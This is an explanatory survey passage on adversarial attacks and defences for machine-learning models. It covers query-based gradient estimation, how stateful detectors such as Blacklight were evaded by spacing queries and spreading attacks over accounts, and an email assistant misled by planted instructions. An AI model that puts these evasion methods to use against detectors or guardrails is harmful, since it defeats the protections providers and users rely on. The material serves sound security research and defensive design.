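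A simple counterexample is a chatbot that answers only 1,000 approved questions and rejects everything else. No unacceptable prompt gets through, even though the theorem applies to its checker as much as to any other. The chatbot is of little use, but the proof doesn't assume that a chatbot is useful.

Adding a requirement that the system be useful could give a sound argument for some policies. Suppose a policy forbids prompts that contain a computer program that would run forever. No filter can apply this rule exactly, because no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. A filter could still block every forbidden prompt by rejecting all prompts that contain programs, but it would also reject many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't address the main question, which is how much a safe system has to refuse.

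Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A complete list of the unacceptable ones therefore exists in principle, though nobody could write it down. The proof has a gap here as well. If short programs can print all the unacceptable prompts, the statement about program length is false for every such prompt. Vassilev counts this as a case where the theorem holds because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but the theorem also requires the statement to be true.

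The conclusion may still be right about today's models, since in experiments attackers have beaten nearly every defence they have tested seriously. The proof adds little to this evidence. Even a sound proof of this kind would show only that a misleading prompt exists. Vassilev acknowledges that the theorem gives attackers no method for finding one, and advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails.

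## What can a defence achieve short of full robustness?

A defence that some attacks still beat can be useful if it makes successful attacks slow, expensive or harmless. The simplest step is to keep the model's weights private, so outsiders can only send inputs and see outputs.

### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who lacks the weights can train or download a substitute model, compute inputs that mislead it, and send them to the target. The share that also mislead the target depends on how similar the two models are, and ranged from 5% to 98% in the superposition experiments. Each attempt takes a single query, so the provider has almost nothing to detect.

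The other method is to work out the gradient from the model's answers. Changing one pixel value at a time would reveal all of it, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would need 3,072 queries for every step of the search. An attack called NES, one of six that Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) study in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, makes do with a rough estimate. It adds normally distributed noise u₁, …, uₙ to the image and computes

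∇L(x) ≈ (1/(σn)) · ( L(x + σu₁) u₁ + … + L(x + σuₙ) uₙ )

where σ is a small number that sets the strength of the noise. For small σ, L(x + σu) is about L(x) + σ(u · ∇L). After multiplying by u and averaging over many draws, the first term cancels, because u is as likely to point one way as the other. The second term leaves exactly ∇L, because the entries of u are independent and have variance 1.

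The estimate doesn't have to be accurate. If the attacker first subtracts L(x) from each loss, 50 draws give a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.13 to the true gradient. That is low, but a single random direction typically has a similarity of 0.018.

If the provider returns only the predicted class, the attacker can start from an image that the model classifies differently from the original and move it towards the original until the predicted class changes. The attacker can then query nearby images to see which side of the decision boundary each is on, and average the results to get a direction to follow.

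According to Feng and colleagues, NES typically needs about 900 queries to reach a chosen wrong class on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and commercial platforms charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that attacks using scores can halve accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 100 queries, while attacks using only labels need thousands. Hiding the scores therefore raises the attacker's bill only from a few cents to a few dollars.

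One defence keeps the scores visible but distorts them. Suppose an attacker moves an image towards a boundary, and the gap between the two highest scores falls from 5 to 2. The defence divides the possible gaps into bands of width 6 and reverses the order within each band, so it aims to report a gap that rises from 1 to 4. An attacker who keeps only the changes that narrow the reported gap will then discard this useful change. With this defence, a CIFAR-10 network kept 80.6% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack at 8/255, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier defence, adversarial training. But the model's answers hardly change, so its misleading inputs remain, and an attack that uses only labels should work about as well as before.

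Keeping a model secret makes attacks harder and more expensive as long as every attack needs queries that the provider can count, charge for and limit. Secrecy only delays an attacker who steals the weights, finds a close substitute, or can test inputs privately on a copy of the product. After that, each further attack takes almost no effort or money.

### Refusing suspicious inputs

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a system's task isn't much easier when it may refuse to answer, even though it then only has to notice that something is wrong. The ten detectors of 2017 had already failed against informed attackers.

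Call a detector robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image received, x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

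Suppose the attacker has moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. The search will find an accepted image, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five.

Nobody could run this classifier on real images. For a detector with a limit of 8/255 on 32 by 32 colour images, the second step may have to search about 10 to the power 2,930 images. The result is still informative, because Tramèr knew of no way to make a classifier more robust by using extra computation when classifying an image. More training data and more training computation both help, but the construction uses neither.

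One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy for l2 changes of up to 2.9. If that were true, the construction would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr found implications like this for 12 of 14 published detectors. Another detector claimed to cope with changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. Most of the 14 had been tested only on fixed attacks. The theorem doesn't prove such claims false, but it means they need as much evidence as a claimed breakthrough in classification.

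A defence can handle larger perturbations if it is allowed to refuse some inputs. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε if it refuses whenever some image within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. Certified results fit this factor of two closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. However, a detector built from that classifier would answer correctly on only 39% of unaltered images.

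The reduction applies to detectors that have no misleading inputs within the limit, so it does not rule out systems like the signature check, where such inputs exist but no feasible search finds them.

### Watching for a search in progress

An attacker who searches by querying the model sends many nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) therefore proposed detecting the search itself. Its system stores each account's recent queries and bans the account when a new query is too similar to 50 earlier ones. Feng and colleagues got past it by spreading an attack over 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack method.

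Blacklight, a system from 2022, compares each query with earlier queries from all users, so an attacker can't evade it by using extra accounts. It computes short codes for overlapping stretches of pixels and rejects a query if too many of its codes match those of an earlier one. None of six standard attacks succeeded against it, but in those tests each attack stopped at its first rejected query.

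Feng and colleagues used the refusals to find out how different two queries must be to avoid being refused. The attacker first sends copies of an image with varying amounts of noise and observes which ones the system refuses. The attacker then spaces later queries just far enough apart, and draws a new query whenever the system still refuses one. The table shows how well this worked against Blacklight, including the average number of queries per successful attempt.

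| Attack | What it sees | Goal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | Scores | Chosen class | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square Attack | Scores | Any error | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Chosen class | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| SurFree | Labels | Any error | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |

Attacking a defended model cost at most about $18 more per misleading image than attacking an undefended one. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary queries, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the evasions to comparing queries one pair at a time.

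In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) trained attacks and defences against each other. When a query looks like part of a search, their defence returns the second most likely class instead of refusing to answer, so the attacker can't easily tell that the search has been detected. Their two attacks didn't need refusals to work, and beat Blacklight on 98% and 78% of CIFAR-10 images with at most 5,000 queries. When they stopped training their own defence and trained the attacks against it, the attacks succeeded between 1% and 39% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary queries fell by less than one percentage point. For malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that its tracker held the success rate of query attacks to a peak of about 18%, compared with more than 60% in most cases for earlier trackers. In both studies the designers of the defence also ran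 the attacks, and the history of Blacklight suggests that the results are provisional until other researchers have attacked these defences.

A defence that tracks queries can't detect the search behind a transfer attack, because the attacker runs it on their own computer. Tracking can at most make a good substitute model harder to get. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one system for detecting model copying can force attackers to open as many as 65 accounts.

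### What a success costs the attacker

Researchers usually measure how many queries an attack needs, but the averages in the table leave out failures. HopSkipJump failed on half of the ImageNet images. If each failure used the full budget of 100,000 queries, the attacker would make about 128,000 queries per success. At $1 per 1,000 queries, each success would cost about $128 instead of $28.

Query counts also don't measure the time people spend on an attack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences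 from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Some defences force the attacker to make more noticeable changes. With 5,000 queries per image, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues misled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average l2 change of 0.41, and an adversarially trained one with 0.75. When Feng and colleagues adapted their method to film reviews protected by Blacklight, it succeeded 78% of the time but altered 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

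### When imperfect protection is enough

A robust model makes more ordinary errors, and whether that is a good trade depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then cost the same when

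z = pA

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust CIFAR-10 models lose 7.6 points on average, so attacks would have to make up 8% of all inputs to justify using one. But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, attacks need to make up only about 0.09% of inputs. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models. They name fraud as an exception, because a swindler can move the loaned money out of reach, while an honest customer may return it.

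Real defences stop only some attacks, but their value can be calculated in a similar way. Suppose a payment service handles a million transactions a month, of which 1,000 are attacks that cost it $200 each when they succeed. A defence that cuts their success rate from 90% to 40% saves $100,000 a month. If it also causes 20,000 extra ordinary errors at $1 each, it still saves $80,000, even though 400 attacks a month succeed. It may save more by discouraging attacks, because attackers who spend $100 on each attempt and gain $200 from each success would now lose money on average.

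This reasoning fails when a single success does irreversible damage. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Keeping that chance below 1% would require cutting the success rate to about one in 30,000 per attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts, and one who finds a misleading input that works everywhere can share it.

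### Designing for a fooled model

When even one successful attack would be unacceptable, it is safer to assume that the attacker will fool the model and to design the system to limit the consequences.

A defence can require agreement from a second check that the attacker can't reach. Suppose a sticker on a speed-limit sign misleads a car's camera half of the time, and a separate check against a map misses the error 2% of the time. If the two fail independently, the car acts on the wrong speed limit 1% of the time. A second image network applied to the same sign would add much less protection, because an image that misleads one network often misleads another. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, also combines different methods. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, such as floods of queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The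 verdict depends on several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer learns little from any one attempt.

A person can also provide the check. Gilmer and colleagues consider a television advertisement with a hidden command that tells a voice assistant to unlock a house. If the assistant asks aloud for confirmation, anyone in the room will hear the request, so disguising the command gains the attacker very little. Confirmation doesn't help when nobody is home, and people who confirm dozens of requests a day tend to stop paying attention to them.

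The third approach is to restrict what untrusted input can cause. An email assistant could be blocked from sending anything while it reads messages from strangers. A planted instruction might still make the assistant write a false summary, but the assistant couldn't send out a passport number. Some designs for AI agents go further and decide the agent's plan before the model reads any outside text.

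Paper records make some errors recoverable. If a compromised printer causes the ballot classifier to misread 1% of ballots, a hand check of 500 ballots chosen at random has a 99.3% chance of including at least one misread ballot. The check works however badly the classifier can be fooled, provided that the selection is random, the people counting are reliable, and nobody has altered the paper. The assistant's guarantee likewise depends on its permission system, and on its designers having closed every other route by which data could leave. Engineers know how to test and audit these conditions, but the system can't guarantee that the model's answers are right.

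### Do real attackers work this way?

Most research on misleading inputs assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and may make only small changes to the input. Gilmer and colleagues could not name a security problem that fits these assumptions, so they object that defence papers adopting them study toy games.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI failures for real cases and found no incident that involved misleading inputs of this kind or gradients. They then obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. This is useful evidence about ordinary criminals, but the collection would not have included a page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they can't prove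 whether real attackers compute gradients.

Gradients are of little use to attackers in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses one example, software that detects intruders from network traffic. Outsiders can't normally query this software, and an attacker can't freely adjust the features it measures because they constrain one another. The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

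Research on these attacks is worth doing even if criminals never use its methods. Carlini and colleagues see robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning that accuracy misses, because tiny changes to an input can reduce a model that outperforms people to guessing. An attacker without gradients can also find the same errors, but more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) predicts that such an attacker would search much as GCG does, but would choose candidates at random instead of using the gradient to shortlist them. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) adds that researchers have made slow progress even on small changes to images, where everyone can agree on what counts as success. The problems they now study in language models are harder to define, solve and measure.

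The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Attackers choose the easiest method, so as long as old tricks work, the absence of gradient attacks is weak evidence about whether a model would resist them. A model that resists every change of 8/255 may also still miss a boxing match filmed from a television screen. A company deciding what to fix first should give more weight to the incidents, but anyone who claims that a model is robust has to address the white-box results.

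### What a defence claim should contain

A claim that others can check begins with the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues want the threat model to state where the attacker starts, in addition to the attacker's knowledge, budget and permitted changes. An attacker who must start from a particular photograph has far less freedom than one who may submit any picture. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is one part of a larger system.

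The evaluation should include attacks designed for the defence, preferably by people who gain from breaking it, and should report the resources they used. Athalye and colleagues set the standard that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, which only a certificate can establish. Where a certificate isn't feasible, releasing the code and weights lets others keep trying to break the defence, but only half of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed had public code.

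For example, a team might report that its classifier is right on 85% of ordinary images and wrongly refuses 2%. It might add that an outside group with the weights and 1,000 hours of computing time reduced its accuracy to 60% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and that certificates cover 30% of images at that limit. If the defence is a detector, a reader can also compare its claimed robustness with that of the best classifier at half the attack distance.
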